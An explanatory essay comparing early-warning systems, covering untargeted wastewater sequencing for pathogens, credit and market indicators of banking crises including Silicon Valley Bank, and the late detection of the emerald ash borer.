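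Researchers found poliovirus in sewage as early as 1939, and routine testing is now common. *Progress and Expansion of the National Wastewater Surveillance System, United States, 2020–2024* (Mark-Carew, Bias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American national system covered about 45 percent of the population in 2024. Most of its laboratories use PCR, which detects a genetic sequence chosen in advance. *Metagenomics*, by the Boston biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compares such tests to pressing Ctrl-F in a document, which works only if you know what word to type. The national system had 31 targets by the end of 2024, and a new virus would not be among them.

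### Reading everything in the sample

Untargeted sequencing, also called metagenomic sequencing, reads whatever genetic material is in the water. The largest American effort is the Coalition for Agnostic Sequencing of Pathogens from Environmental Reservoirs (CASPER). SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning* describes its procedure. Partners collect sewage every week, usually with an automatic sampler that combines small amounts taken over many hours. A laboratory extracts the genetic material, using methods that favour viruses but don't target any particular one, and a machine reads about a billion short fragments from each sample. It reads each fragment from both ends, and each pair counts here as one read.

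Software then compares the reads with known genomes, and the system raises an automatic alert if a read matches a known dangerous pathogen. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues analysed four older data sets, in which viruses that infect humans typically made up only 3 to 18 reads per million.

Detecting a virus that is missing from the databases requires another method. The most general one is to look for any sequence whose share of the reads grows exponentially from week to week. Nucleic Acid Observatory's *NAO Updates, July 2025* (2025), from the group now called SecureBio Detection, describes a test of this method on 84 billion reads from a single city. The software found growing sequences and organisms, but so many short sequences were growing that the group could not piece them together into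 longer ones at scale, so it turned to methods it could finish sooner. One of these looks for signs of genetic engineering, such as a read that joins pieces of different genomes. As of late 2025, SecureBio was using CASPER data to look for known and engineered pathogens. Natural viruses unlike anything in the databases were still the hardest to catch, even though they are the best reason to sequence everything.

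### How many reads an infection leaves

To compare sewage systems, Grimm and colleagues use a measure called relative abundance at 1 percent incidence, or RA(1%). It is the fraction of all reads that would come from a virus in a week when 1 percent of the population caught it. (For lasting infections such as HIV, they use the percentage of people who have the virus.)

They combined 481 sewage samples with public-health estimates of how common 11 viruses were at the time. Their statistical model assumes that a virus's expected share of the reads is proportional to its incidence, and estimates the conversion factor separately for each virus and study. For SARS-CoV-2, RA(1%) ranged from 0.4 to 240 reads per billion. Since the model adjusted for infection rates, they attribute much of the variation to differences in sewers and laboratory methods. Norovirus, which spreads through the gut, was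 much easier to find. The untargeted data contained no influenza reads.

The table gives their estimates for detecting a virus at one site by the time 1 percent of people have been infected, if 100 reads count as a detection.

| Source of sewage data | Norovirus: reads per week | Norovirus: cost per year | SARS-CoV-2: reads per week | SARS-CoV-2: cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Southern California | 870,000 | $52,200 | 1.7 billion | $271,000 |
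| San Francisco Bay Area | 8 million | $86,800 | 430 million | $144,000 |
| Ohio | 1.2 billion | $141,000 | 260 billion | $11.8 million |

Earlier detection costs more. Catching SARS-CoV-2 at 0.01 percent would cost about $2 million a year using the Bay Area's figures and $7.9 million using Southern California's. Laboratories can reduce this to $69,100 and $287,000 by adding probes, designed for particular viruses, that pull those viruses out of the sample before sequencing. But Grimm and colleagues warn that the probes may make the system less sensitive to unexpected viruses.

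Sequencing itself has become cheap. At the Nucleic Acid Observatory's July 2025 figure of about $3 per billion genetic letters, sequencing a CASPER-sized sample costs roughly $900, not counting collection and preparation.

The same numbers can be turned round to ask how far an outbreak will have spread before a given system notices it. Each week's reads are proportional to that week's new infections, so the running total of reads is proportional to the total number of people infected so far:

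share infected at detection = 1% × reads needed ÷ (reads per weekly sample × RA(1%))

At a billion reads a week and the Bay Area's RA(1%) of 240 per billion, a virus that had infected 1 percent of people would have left 240 reads. It would reach 100 reads after infecting about 0.4 percent of people, or 4,200 in a city of one million. With Southern California's figure, it would reach 100 reads at 1.7 percent. With Ohio's, it could infect everyone without leaving 100 reads. Norovirus in Southern California would reach 100 reads after infecting about 9 people in a million.

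For a respiratory virus, detection at 0.4 percent is not especially early. The median estimate is that 109,000 Americans, or 0.03 percent of the population, had been infected by 12 March 2020. Even at the Bay Area's sensitivity, sewage sequencing would have reached 100 reads by then only in places where the share of people infected was about 13 times the national average. Accepting 10 reads as a detection would lower the threshold to 0.04 percent but cause more false alarms. Newer laboratory methods may also be more sensitive than the ones used for these data sets, which date from 2020 to 2022.

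### Nineteen days in Cook County

CASPER has since produced far more data. *Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,206 samples collected between December 2023 and December 2025 at 27 sites in nine states, which together serve 13 million people. For SARS-CoV-2, influenza A and respiratory syncytial virus, the results followed the same trends as clinical data and PCR tests of sewage.

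One detection shows how sensitive the method can be. In *Detection of a Single Measles Infection Using Untargeted Ultra-Deep Metagenomic Sequencing*, Poretsky, Dhiman and colleagues (2026) found 43 measles reads among more than 900 million from a Cook County, Illinois, treatment plant that serves over a million people. The county had one known patient, an unvaccinated child who had caught measles abroad, and the reads matched the child's virus almost exactly.

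If one case in a million always left that many reads, measles would have an RA(1%) about 2,000 times the Bay Area's figure for SARS-CoV-2. At least part of this difference is more likely due to luck. PCR tests of samples from 7, 10 and 21 September found no measles, and one person's contribution to a 300-million-gallon flow is bound to be uneven. SecureBio (2026) reports 21 measles detections by March 2026, but notes that nobody can calculate the method's sensitivity without knowing how many cases it missed.

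The child fell ill on 12 September 2025, and the plant took the sample on 14 September. The researchers received the sequencing data on 3 October, 19 days later. By then the health department knew about the child and was working to contain the disease, so the alert changed nothing.

A new virus could spread far in those 19 days. Suppose a sample contains the decisive read when 0.4 percent of people have been infected. The table shows how many would have been infected by the time anyone saw the result. It ignores the slowdown as the virus runs out of people to infect.

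| Days from sample to result | Infected, 3-day doubling | Infected, 5-day doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| 7 | 2% | 1.1% |
| 14 | 11% | 3% |
| 19 | 34% | 6% |

Processing has become faster. SecureBio reports a record of seven days, from taking a sample on 9 March 2026 to calling local health officials on 16 March. It has received $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, partly to cut the usual time from fourteen days to three. For an outbreak that doubles every three days, saving those 11 days is worth as much as making the detector 13 times as sensitive. Achieving that sensitivity with more sequencing would cost about $10,500 more per sample, or $15 million a year for 27 sites sampled weekly.

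Much of the delay can come after the laboratory work. In the national PCR system, Mark-Carew and colleagues found a median of seven days between collecting a sample and uploading the result. Laboratories usually tested the sample within two or three days, and the upload took another four days.

### How far sewage runs ahead of the clinic

Most evidence on how early sewage gives warning comes from PCR tests for SARS-CoV-2. One of the longest studies, *Long-term wastewater surveillance of SARS-CoV-2* (Liabeuf, Toubiana and colleagues, 2026), compared 345 samples from Montpellier, France, with 15 health indicators over more than five years. During the pandemic, virus levels in sewage changed 8 to 12 days before hospital admissions did. But the lead time varied greatly between waves, and the health indicator moved first in 13.5 percent of the statistically significant comparisons. In the first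 Omicron wave, medical and emergency visits for suspected COVID-19 rose before the sewage signal did.

Other places had shorter leads. *Wastewater Monitoring During the COVID-19 Pandemic in the Veneto Region, Italy* reports that sewage peaked an average of 5.2 days before cases. Before mass vaccination, sewage in Ottawa and Hamilton, Canada, led reported cases by 5 to 10 days and hospital admissions by 10 to 14 days, according to the review *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine*. Afterwards, it no longer led cases, and its lead over admissions fell to 3 to 4 days. At a school campus in New York State, *Precision public health in schools enabled by wastewater surveillance* found that sewage data best matched cases one day after sampling.

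The way researchers calculate lead times can also overstate how early sewage testing gives warning. They usually shift one curve against the other until they match best, but epidemic curves are smooth, so they stay correlated over a wide range of shifts. *Wastewater-Based Surveillance of SARS-CoV-2 and Modeling of COVID-19 Infection Trends* describes a warning window of up to 17 days, although its sewage readings matched same-day infections best.

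These leads are also counted from the day of sampling, before anyone has a result. If Montpellier's results had taken seven days, the American median, its 8 to 12 days of notice would have shrunk to between one and five. Hospital figures arrive late too, so the advantage over what officials can actually see may be larger. Early warning of infections is useful only if infections still predict harm. In 2025, Denmark's Statens Serum Institut, which runs the national sewage programme, reported high levels of SARS-CoV-2 without the rise in hospital patients that had accompanied them in earlier years.

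Measles better shows how sewage testing performs when a disease arrives somewhere new. CIDRAP's *Look to the sewers* (2026) reports that in New Mexico in 2025, sewage tested positive within a week of the first confirmed cases in Sandoval County and 12 days before cases began to emerge in Luna County. Chaves County had a positive sample but no cases. Envirotech Online's *How sequencing-based wastewater epidemiology detected measles first* reports that health officials in Houston confirmed two cases less than two weeks after sequencing detected the virus in sewage. Wisconsin found measles in sewage in February 2026 and learned of the patient later the same day.

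None of this directly measures the lead for an unknown virus. Untargeted sequencing generally needs more infections than PCR to detect a virus, which shortens the lead. But doctors would have no test for the new disease, so the clinical signal would also come later than it did for COVID-19 in 2021 or measles in 2025.

### What the method misses

Sewage sequencing is weakest for viruses that people shed in small amounts. The Nucleic Acid Observatory found common cold viruses harder to detect in sewage than SARS-CoV-2, and Grimm and colleagues found no reads from hepatitis C, human papillomavirus or herpes simplex 1 in at least two of their data sets. CASPER's methods also favour viruses over bacteria, and sewer sampling misses homes with septic tanks. Pooled nasal swabs appear to be more sensitive than city sewage for respiratory infections, according to SecureBio's *Investigating the Sensitivity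 of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection*. SecureBio now collects swabs from volunteers in Boston.

Targeted tests can fail even on a familiar virus. Pray, Roguet and colleagues describe a second Wisconsin patient in *Genotype-Specific Detection of Measles Virus Using Wastewater Surveillance*. One of the most widely used American sewage tests missed this patient's virus in all eight samples because a mutation had changed the sequence the test targets. Fewer than 2 percent of the relevant measles genomes carried the mutation before developers designed the test, but 75 percent did in the months after its release. Untargeted sequencing found the virus, though with only five reads.

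### After an alert

Most flags turn out to be harmless. By July 2025, the Nucleic Acid Observatory's search for engineered genomes had covered 892 billion reads and flagged 413 groups of them for human review. Most were false positives. 43 were genuine but posed no hazard to people, and came mostly from laboratory contamination. AI models now handle the clear-cut cases, which SecureBio says has cut the reviewers' workload by about 80 percent.

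If a flag survives review, analysts try to extend the suspicious read into a longer piece of genome. *High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends repeat sampling and confirmation with a second method, such as PCR. This is sensible because sewage readings vary even when the number of infected people stays the same, as Nauta, McManus and colleagues (2023) showed in a simulation in *Early detection of local SARS-CoV-2 outbreaks by wastewater surveillance*. But the next weekly sample can be up to seven days away, and infections that double every 3 days grow fivefold in a week.

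Officials know how to respond to measles. In Wisconsin they informed the public, traced the first patient's contacts and listed the places where people might have caught the virus. With an unknown sequence, they have no symptoms to ask doctors about and no patient to start from, so they first need a test that can find infected people. The Wisconsin case gives a rough idea of how long it takes to develop one without an emergency to speed up the work. The developers of the faulty measles test released a corrected version 29 days after the state learned of the second patient, although they had public genomes and only needed to add one probe.

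## Banking crises: 2007 to 2009 and Silicon Valley Bank

Some warnings of banking crises come years ahead, because the debts that make a crisis possible build up slowly and statistical agencies count them every quarter. Economists can use measurements called vulnerability indicators to judge how exposed a banking system is, and so whether a crisis has become more likely, but not when it will start. Other financial measurements, such as the interest rates banks charge each other or the speed at which depositors withdraw their money, do change close to the event, but most of them change only once a run has begun.

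### How distress spreads between banks

A bank's capital is the difference between what it owns and what it owes. Capital absorbs losses, but it is small relative to what the bank owns. Distress spreads between banks in three main ways, and all three were at work between 2007 and 2009.

When a borrower fails, the first losses fall directly on its lenders, which may fail too. The investment bank Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. The next day the Reserve Primary Fund, an American money-market fund that held Lehman's debt, announced that its one-dollar shares were worth less than a dollar, and investors began pulling money out of similar funds.

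Forced sales can spread losses even between banks that have never lent to each other. A bank with $100 of assets and $4 of capital has assets equal to 25 times its capital. If prices fall by 1 percent, it has $99 of assets and $3 of capital, and the ratio rises to 33. To get back to 25 without raising new capital, it has to sell $24 of assets, about a quarter of what it holds. Those sales lower prices further, so every other bank holding the same assets takes a loss and must also sell assets or raise capital to restore its ratio.

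The third channel is the withdrawal of short-term funding. Banks borrow for days or weeks and lend for years, so they depend on creditors to keep renewing their loans. A creditor who suspects that others will withdraw has good reason to withdraw first, which gives the remaining creditors more reason to suspect the same. Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender that raised most of its money in financial markets, ran short of funding when those markets seized up in August 2007, and its depositors were queuing in the street by mid-September.

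*Contagion in financial networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2010) models how failures spread among banks that lend to each other. In a simplified version, each bank has $100 of assets, including $20 of loans to other banks, and $4 of capital. If a bank has lent equally to four others and one of them fails and repays nothing, the lender loses $5 and fails too. If it has spread the same $20 over eight banks, one failure costs it $2.50 and it survives. But two failures would still cost it $5, and because every bank now has many more connections, failures that do start to spread can reach almost the whole network.

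Gai and Kapadia call such a system robust yet fragile, meaning that contagion is unlikely but extremely widespread when it does occur. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2011) found something similar in another model. Spreading obligations more evenly makes that system more stable as long as shocks are few and small, but once shocks pass a certain number or size, the same dense links spread the damage.

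Small failures are a less reliable warning in a dense banking network than in an epidemic, where the first hundred cases give some information about the next thousand. The network can absorb one shock after another, which looks like evidence of safety, and then fail almost everywhere at the next shock. Gai and Kapadia draw this conclusion about the years before 2007, when the system withstood some fairly large shocks. They also note that the network's complexity makes the potential for contagion difficult to assess, so outsiders can't easily judge the risk by inspecting the network instead.

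### The credit-to-GDP gap

Economists who want an earlier sign therefore look at how much debt has accumulated. The best-known measure is the credit-to-GDP gap, which Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe proposed in 2002. It is the debt of households and non-financial businesses, as a percentage of GDP, minus the long-run trend of that ratio. A gap of 10 means the ratio is 10 percentage points above its trend. The trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter, so the gap doesn't rely on hindsight.

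Drehmann (2013), in *Total credit as an early warning indicator for systemic banking crises*, tested the gap on 39 economies and 33 crises, with data starting in 1970 at the earliest. A signal counted as correct if a crisis began within three years.

| Threshold for a signal (percentage points) | Crises preceded by a signal | Noise-to-signal ratio | Calm periods with a false signal |
|---|---|---|---|
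| 2 | 91% | 48% | 44% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | 35% |
| 6 | 82% | 33% | 27% |
| 8 | 79% | 26% | 21% |
| 10 | 70% | 22% | 15% |

The noise-to-signal ratio in the last column is the share of calm periods with a false signal divided by the share of crises correctly predicted. *Early warning indicators of banking crises*, a later paper by Aldasoro, Borio and Drehmann, covered 30 crises and found similar results. With a threshold of 9, the gap predicted 80 percent of crises, and the noise-to-signal ratio was about 26 percent.

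That ratio compares the rate of false signals in calm periods with the rate of correct signals before crises. Because calm periods are far more common, false signals can outnumber correct ones even when the ratio is low. Suppose that 120 of every 1,000 quarters fall within three years before a crisis. At a threshold of 9, the gap gives at most 96 correct signals in those quarters and about 180 false ones in the other 880, so only about a third of the signals are correct. If the ratio meant about one false signal for every four correct ones, four in five would be correct. Aldasoro and colleagues interpret the ratio this way when they describe 20 percent as one false call for every five correct, but elsewhere in the same article they put the chance of a crisis after a breach at around 50 percent, as a rule of thumb.

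Some of the signals counted as false were only early. In Britain the gap crossed the threshold more than three years before both the 1991 and the 2007 crises, and the test counts the earliest quarters above the threshold as errors. Germany's gap was high around 2000 and no crisis followed, though Drehmann argues that German banks came under enough stress in the next few years to have justified extra capital. The table therefore overstates how common false alarms are in the strict sense of warnings that were followed by no harm even though nobody acted on them.

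Regulators respond slowly, which uses up much of a three-year warning. Under Basel III, the international banking rules agreed after the crisis, they can require banks to hold an additional buffer of capital during a boom. The guidelines use the credit gap as a common reference point, with the buffer starting at a gap of 2 and reaching its maximum at 10. Banks then have a year to comply. Drehmann and Juselius (2012), in *Improving EWIs for banking crises*, add to that year the delay in publishing the data and the time policymakers spend watching a trend before they trust it. They conclude that a signal has to arrive at least one and a half to two years before a crisis, so a signal three years ahead leaves a margin of 12 to 18 months.

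They also set a maximum useful lead time of about five years. An earlier warning may do little good, because booms are popular and political pressure against restrictions builds over time. An epidemiologist would rarely turn down an earlier warning, but a bank regulator might if acting on it means defending an unpopular rule for six years without a crisis.

*Evaluating early warning indicators of banking crises* (2013) found that the credit gap is the best indicator at longer horizons, while the debt service ratio, the share of income that borrowers spend on interest and repayments, is better at shorter ones. Aldasoro and colleagues score each indicator by the probability that it is higher in a randomly chosen pre-crisis quarter than in a randomly chosen calm one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Three years before a crisis, the credit gap scored 0.77 and the debt service ratio 0.69. One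 quarter before, the credit gap scored 0.80 and the debt service ratio 0.84.

House prices, by contrast, become a less reliable signal as a crisis approaches. Measured against their trend, they score 0.72 two years ahead but only 0.43 in the last quarter, slightly worse than chance, because they tend to stop rising before the crisis arrives. An official watching in real time cannot tell whether the slowdown is a welcome correction or the start of a crisis. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore check whether house prices were far above trend at any point in the previous three years, not whether they still are. Combining this measure with debt considerably lowers the rate of false signals.

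The gap also depends on which debts count as credit. In Britain before 2007, the gap showed no large build-up when it included only bank lending, but total credit had been rising well above trend since the early 2000s. Much of the boom's money came from outside the banks, through securitisation, in which lenders bundle loans and sell them to investors. Anyone measuring total credit could therefore have seen a warning several years ahead, but no rule yet tied that measure to any action.

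### Booms in credit and prices together

Timothy Geithner, one of the three officials who led the American response in 2008, later wrote that "financial crises cannot be reliably anticipated or preempted". Greenwood, Hanson and colleagues (2022) quote him and disagree in *Predictable Financial Crises*. They searched data from 42 countries between 1950 and 2016 for years when debt and asset prices had both grown fast over the previous three years.

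"Predictable Financial Crises" puts a country in the business "red zone" when growth in business debt relative to GDP was in the top fifth of all observations and growth in share prices was in the top third. The household red zone uses household debt and house prices in the same way. The paper finds that a country in a red zone has about a 40 percent chance of a crisis beginning within three years, compared with about 7 percent in normal times.

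| Sector in the red zone | Country-years | Followed by a crisis within three years | Crises with such a year in the three years before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 75 | 45% | 20 of 50 |
| Household | 114 | 37% | 21 of 44 |
| Either | 170 | 36% | 32 of 50 |
| Both at once | 19 | 79% | 7 of 44 |

The 40 percent figure matches the pooled average of the first two rows, but it counts the 19 years with both kinds of boom twice, and those were the most dangerous years. Counting each year once gives 36 percent. There are also fewer independent cases than red-zone years, because red-zone years come in streaks. Denmark was in the business zone in 2005, 2006 and 2007 and had its crisis in 2008, so one crisis counts as three correct predictions. Greenwood and colleagues allow for this in their significance tests, and the relationship remains statistically significant.

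Hindsight is a more serious worry, since the thresholds come from the whole period, including 2008. Recalculating them using only earlier data reduced the increase in risk from 38 to 34 percentage points for business booms and from 30 to 24 for household booms. Stopping the analysis in 2000 hardly changed the business result and made the household one stronger. An economist in 2000 could therefore have found much the same pattern, though perhaps a weaker one if she had also had to set the thresholds from the data available then.

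Even so, most red-zone years were not followed by a crisis within three years, and 18 of the 50 crises had no red-zone year before them. With looser thresholds, 41 of the 50 crises are preceded by a flagged year, but only a fifth of flagged years are followed by a crisis. Output after false alarms was close to normal, which Greenwood and colleagues take as a hint that false alarms do little economic harm. This is weak evidence, because it mostly reflects booms that faded on their own, not what government restrictions would have cost.

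The United States was in the household red zone from 2002 to 2006. Allowing for booms in other countries as well, Greenwood and colleagues estimate that its risk of a crisis within three years rose from 31 percent in 2002 to 51 percent in 2006. If a response takes two years, a regulator who acted on the first signal would have had about three years to spare before 2007. But they would have spent those years restraining a housing boom based on a forecast that was, at first, more likely than not to be wrong. A later signal would have been easier to defend but would have left less time to respond. The model in *Macro-financial vulnerabilities and future financial stress* would have issued a warning for the United States in the second quarter of 2006, five quarters before money markets froze, and banks need four quarters just to comply with a higher capital requirement.

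Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel were much more sceptical in *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis: Early Warning*, first circulated in 2009. They tested whether more than sixty possible causes, measured in 2006 or earlier, explained how badly each of 107 countries suffered in 2008. The causes included credit conditions, house and share prices, trade imbalances and regulation. They judged the damage by each country's output, stock market, credit rating and exchange rate. Most of the commonly cited causes explained very little. Rose and Spiegel argued that if indicators cannot identify which countries will suffer in a crisis whose date is known, we should doubt systems that also have to predict the date.

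The two results conflict less than they seem. Greenwood and colleagues ask whether a banking crisis will begin in a given country within three years, using data from many decades. Rose and Spiegel ask how much damage one global crisis did in each country, and they deliberately leave out contagion from abroad. A country can suffer badly without having had a boom. German banks lost money mainly on American and Irish assets, and Germany was far from a red zone in 2007. But a third of the countries in the sample were in one, and when Greenwood and colleagues account for this, their estimate of Germany's risk rises to 37 percent.

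Rose and Spiegel's objection is still partly valid, because domestic indicators are better at identifying dangerous periods than at ranking countries by how much they will suffer, and finance ministers mostly want to know about their own country.

### Why market prices looked calm

Market prices gave little early warning, even though thousands of investors with money at stake revise them every minute, while debt statistics are quarterly. In January 2007 the VIX, an index of how much investors expect American share prices to move, closed below 10, roughly half its long-run average. Until August 2007, banks lent to each other for three months at only about a tenth of a percentage point above the expected central-bank rate. That premium passed three percentage points in October 2008, after Lehman had failed. It measured the panic accurately but, like intensive-care admissions in March 2020,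 was a lagging indicator.

Markus Brunnermeier and Yuliy Sannikov offer an explanation in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector* (2014). In their model, banks respond to a calmer economy by borrowing more against the same capital. Shocks become smaller, but the system becomes more sensitive to them, so the risk of a crisis persists and may even grow. Brunnermeier and Sannikov call this the volatility paradox.

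Many banks limit their holdings so that the loss on a bad day, estimated from recent price movements, stays below a fixed sum. If measured volatility halves, the same limit allows a position twice as large. If volatility then returns to its old level, a bank that doubled its position faces an estimated bad-day loss of twice the limit and has to sell. Other banks with similar rules have to sell at the same time, which activates the forced-sale channel.

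Jon Danielsson, Marcela Valenzuela and Ilknur Zer tested the idea in *Learning from History* (2018), using share prices from 60 countries over as much as 211 years. They found that long periods of unusually low volatility for a country predicted banking crises, and that credit and bank borrowing tended to rise during those periods. The level of volatility itself had no predictive value. Prolonged calm is therefore a warning sign for banking crises, whereas ecologists treat growing fluctuations as one statistical sign that a lake is losing resilience.

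This finding makes calm markets useful to a patient regulator, but it doesn't solve the problem of timing, because calm can last for years and the public sees no reason to accept restrictions while it does.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) was a Californian bank that served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets roughly tripled between 2019 and 2021 as start-ups deposited the money they had raised, and it put much of that money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year loses about a fifth of its market price if new bonds pay 4 percent. By the end of 2022, SVB's accounts showed around $15 billion of losses on bonds that it intended to hold to maturity, nearly as much as all its capital. More than 90 percent of its deposits were above the limit for federal insurance, so customers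 had a strong reason to withdraw their money if they became worried about the bank.

The Federal Reserve supervised Silicon Valley Bank through its San Francisco branch and later reviewed its own performance. The review (Federal Reserve, 2023) covers 2017 to 8 March 2023, the day before the run. We can use it and *Bank Oversight* (Barr, 2023), the congressional testimony of the Fed's head of supervision, Michael Barr, to compare how long each warning sign was visible with how long the bank had left.

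| Date | Event | Time before closure |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | Supervisors issue six findings on how SVB manages its cash and funding | More than a year |
| May 2022 | Three findings on the board, risk management and internal audit | 10 months |
| November 2022 | A finding on interest-rate risk | 4 months |
| Mid-February 2023 | Fed staff brief the Board of Governors, naming SVB | About 3 weeks |
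| 8 March 2023 | SVB announces a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise capital | 2 days |
| 9 March 2023 | Depositors withdraw about $42 billion | 1 day |

Supervisors knew about the weakness and had told the bank's managers. Fortune (2023) reported that the San Francisco Fed had warned management multiple times, including about the bank's bonds. When SVB failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times the average for comparable banks.

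The warnings did not lead to prompt correction. The Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable SVB was as it grew, and had not done enough to make the bank fix the problems they did find. Interest-rate risk is the clearest case. Examiners noted deficiencies in 2020, 2021 and 2022 but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They then planned to lower the bank's rating for that risk, but SVB failed before they had finished. The review describes a culture in which supervisors kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus. In terms of the lead-time formula, the decision took longer than the entire lead time.

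Rising interest rates hurt many banks in 2022 and nearly all of them survived, so treating bond losses alone as a warning would have produced many false alarms. SVB had both bond losses and uninsured depositors who worked in the same industry and talked to each other, and this combination was visible in its published accounts. Supervisors also had milder options than closing the bank, such as insisting a year earlier that it reduce its interest-rate risk or arrange emergency funding.

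The process sped up sharply on 9 March. Depositors tried to withdraw $42 billion that day, and the bank ended it with a cash balance of minus $958 million, according to an order by California's bank regulator reported by Fortune (2023). NBC Palm Springs' *Takeaways from the Senate hearing on recent bank failures* (2023) reports that Barr told senators customers had sought another $100 billion for the following day. Together, the two sums equaled about 85 percent of the bank's deposits.

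Two days are too few to fit a growth curve, but if withdrawal requests rose from $42 billion to $100 billion in a day, they doubled in about 19 hours. That growth could not have lasted, because hardly any deposits would have been left to withdraw on the third day. The Fed's review cites an estimate that Washington Mutual, the largest American bank failure, lost $19 billion over 16 days in 2008. SVB lost more than twice as much in one day. Its customers could move money from their phones, and many of them belonged to the same investor networks, so news spread faster and withdrawals followed more quickly.

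SVB's last resort was the discount window, through which the Fed lends to banks against collateral. Claims Journal's *Many to Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure, Fed Official Tells Congress* (2023) quotes Barr's account of how Fed staff and the bank worked through that afternoon and evening and the next morning to pledge as much collateral as they could. They didn't pledge enough in time, and regulators closed the bank on Friday 10 March. According to the review, SVB had not tested its ability to borrow from the discount window in 2022 and did not have the right arrangements in place. It was still trying to make them during the run, whereas Taiwan had built its command centre and database years before COVID-19. Better preparation would probably have bought the bank some hours or days, but it is less clear that SVB could have covered $142 billion of withdrawals on any terms.

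The authorities responded better to the danger to other banks. On Sunday 12 March they guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had just failed in New York, and the Fed offered to lend to other banks against the face value of their bonds instead of the lower market price. The guarantee removed depositors' reason to run from those two banks, and the loan offer reduced the pressure on others to sell bonds at a loss. Officials also had a weekend to decide, with most banks closed, which helped greatly because withdrawals could double in less than a day. First Republic, another Californian bank with many uninsured deposits, still failed on 1 May, but the run did not spread through the banking system as runs had in 2008.

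### AI borrowing in November 2026

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, contains a current example of a warning without a date. Companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and the Bank describes the financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The Bank believes this financing is tying the global financial system more closely together and making stress in one area more likely to spread to another. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports that the Bank estimates the large cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025 and about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

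The historical indicators only partly help us judge how serious this is. The bonds come to roughly 1 percent of American GDP. A country's business debt must grow by about 9 percentage points of GDP in three years for the country to enter the business red zone. Three years of borrowing at this pace would supply about a third of that, even if the companies repaid nothing. Chip makers and data-centre operators are borrowing too, and some of their debt is harder to see. As in Britain before 2007, a measure that counted only bank lending would miss much of the growth.

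Markets were also less calm than in early 2007. The Bank reports repeated swings in what investors expect AI companies to earn, and higher volatility, with limited spillovers between markets so far. The system absorbed those swings, but this is reassuring only up to a point. If Gai and Kapadia are right, a densely connected system can absorb many moderate shocks before one hits that it cannot absorb, and the Bank is concerned that the connections are getting denser. The Bank does not say when any of this might go wrong, and the record of vulnerability indicators suggests that it could not predict this reliably.

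## Invasive species: the emerald ash borer and the seaweed Caulerpa

An invasive species is an organism that people carry to a new region, where it spreads and does damage. Like debt before a banking crisis, it can build up for years before the damage begins, but no agency publishes a quarterly count of it. For there to be a warning, someone has to notice an unfamiliar organism while it still covers a small area.

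The emerald ash borer had been spreading near Detroit for most of a decade when scientists identified it in 2002, and it has since killed tens of millions of trees. By contrast, the seaweed Caulerpa covered about a thousand square metres of a Californian lagoon when divers found it in June 2000, and officials announced six years later that it was gone.

### A decade under the bark

The emerald ash borer is a small green beetle from north-eastern Asia. Females lay eggs in crevices in ash bark, and the larvae tunnel through the living, sap-carrying tissue underneath. A few tunnels leave most of the sap flow intact, so a recently infested tree keeps a full crown. The crown thins only once the tunnels have cut off much of the flow. *Microbial Control of Invasive Forest Pests with Entomopathogenic Fungi* reports that infested trees usually die within two to six years.

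Marche (2012) reports that landscapers and arborists around Detroit responded slowly to the early ash deaths and that residents were indifferent. Another year passed before anyone identified the beetle as the cause. The suburbs had planted ash in large numbers decades earlier, so the beetle had plenty to eat. Entomologists knew little about it even in Asia, where it is scarce and does little harm to local trees.

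In 2002 nobody knew how long the emerald ash borer had been in south-eastern Michigan. Siegert, McCullough and colleagues (2014) used tree rings to estimate when it arrived, in *Dendrochronological reconstruction of the epicentre and early spread of emerald ash borer*. Between 2004 and 2006 they sampled a grid covering 1.5 million hectares, taking thin cores from dead, declining and healthy-looking ashes. Trees in one region share the same good and bad growing years, so researchers can date a dead tree's rings by matching their widths with those of trees of known date. The outermost ring gives the year of death. The earliest ashes killed by the beetle had died in 1997. Since infested trees take years to die, they concluded that the beetle was probably established by the early to mid-1990s at the latest.

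The tree rings also showed that tree deaths advanced by 3.84 kilometres a year from 1998 to 2001, and by 12.97 kilometres a year from 2001 to 2003. The spread accelerated because of satellite colonies, which people helped to start by moving the beetle. About seven new colonies formed each year, an average of 24.5 kilometres away, and the main infestation then merged with them. Someone who measured the speed in 2001 would have expected the front to take 26 years to travel 100 kilometres, but at the speed of the next two years it would take less than eight.

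A rough calculation puts the zone of dead ash in 2002, when the invasion was discovered, at about 25 kilometres in radius, or some 1,900 square kilometres, assuming the front moved outward evenly at those speeds. The beetles had already spread beyond it, into trees that still looked healthy. If those trees took two years to die and the front kept its later speed, the infested area was about 50 kilometres in radius, four times the area of the visible damage. COVID-19 case counts in March 2020 also lagged behind the spread of infection, though by two weeks rather than two years or more.

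### Seventeen years of quarantine

The beetle was established in both the United States and Canada by the end of 2002 (Haack, Baranchikov and colleagues, 2015), and both governments tried to contain it. *Emerald Ash Borer* (Poland and McCullough, 2006) describes restrictions on moving ash trees, logs and firewood, and estimates that up to 15 million trees had been lost by 2006. Canada also felled the ashes in a strip of south-western Ontario about 10 kilometres wide, as a kind of firebreak, but the beetle soon appeared on the far side. This is unsurprising, since the tree-ring results put the average jump to a new colony at more than twice the width of the strip.

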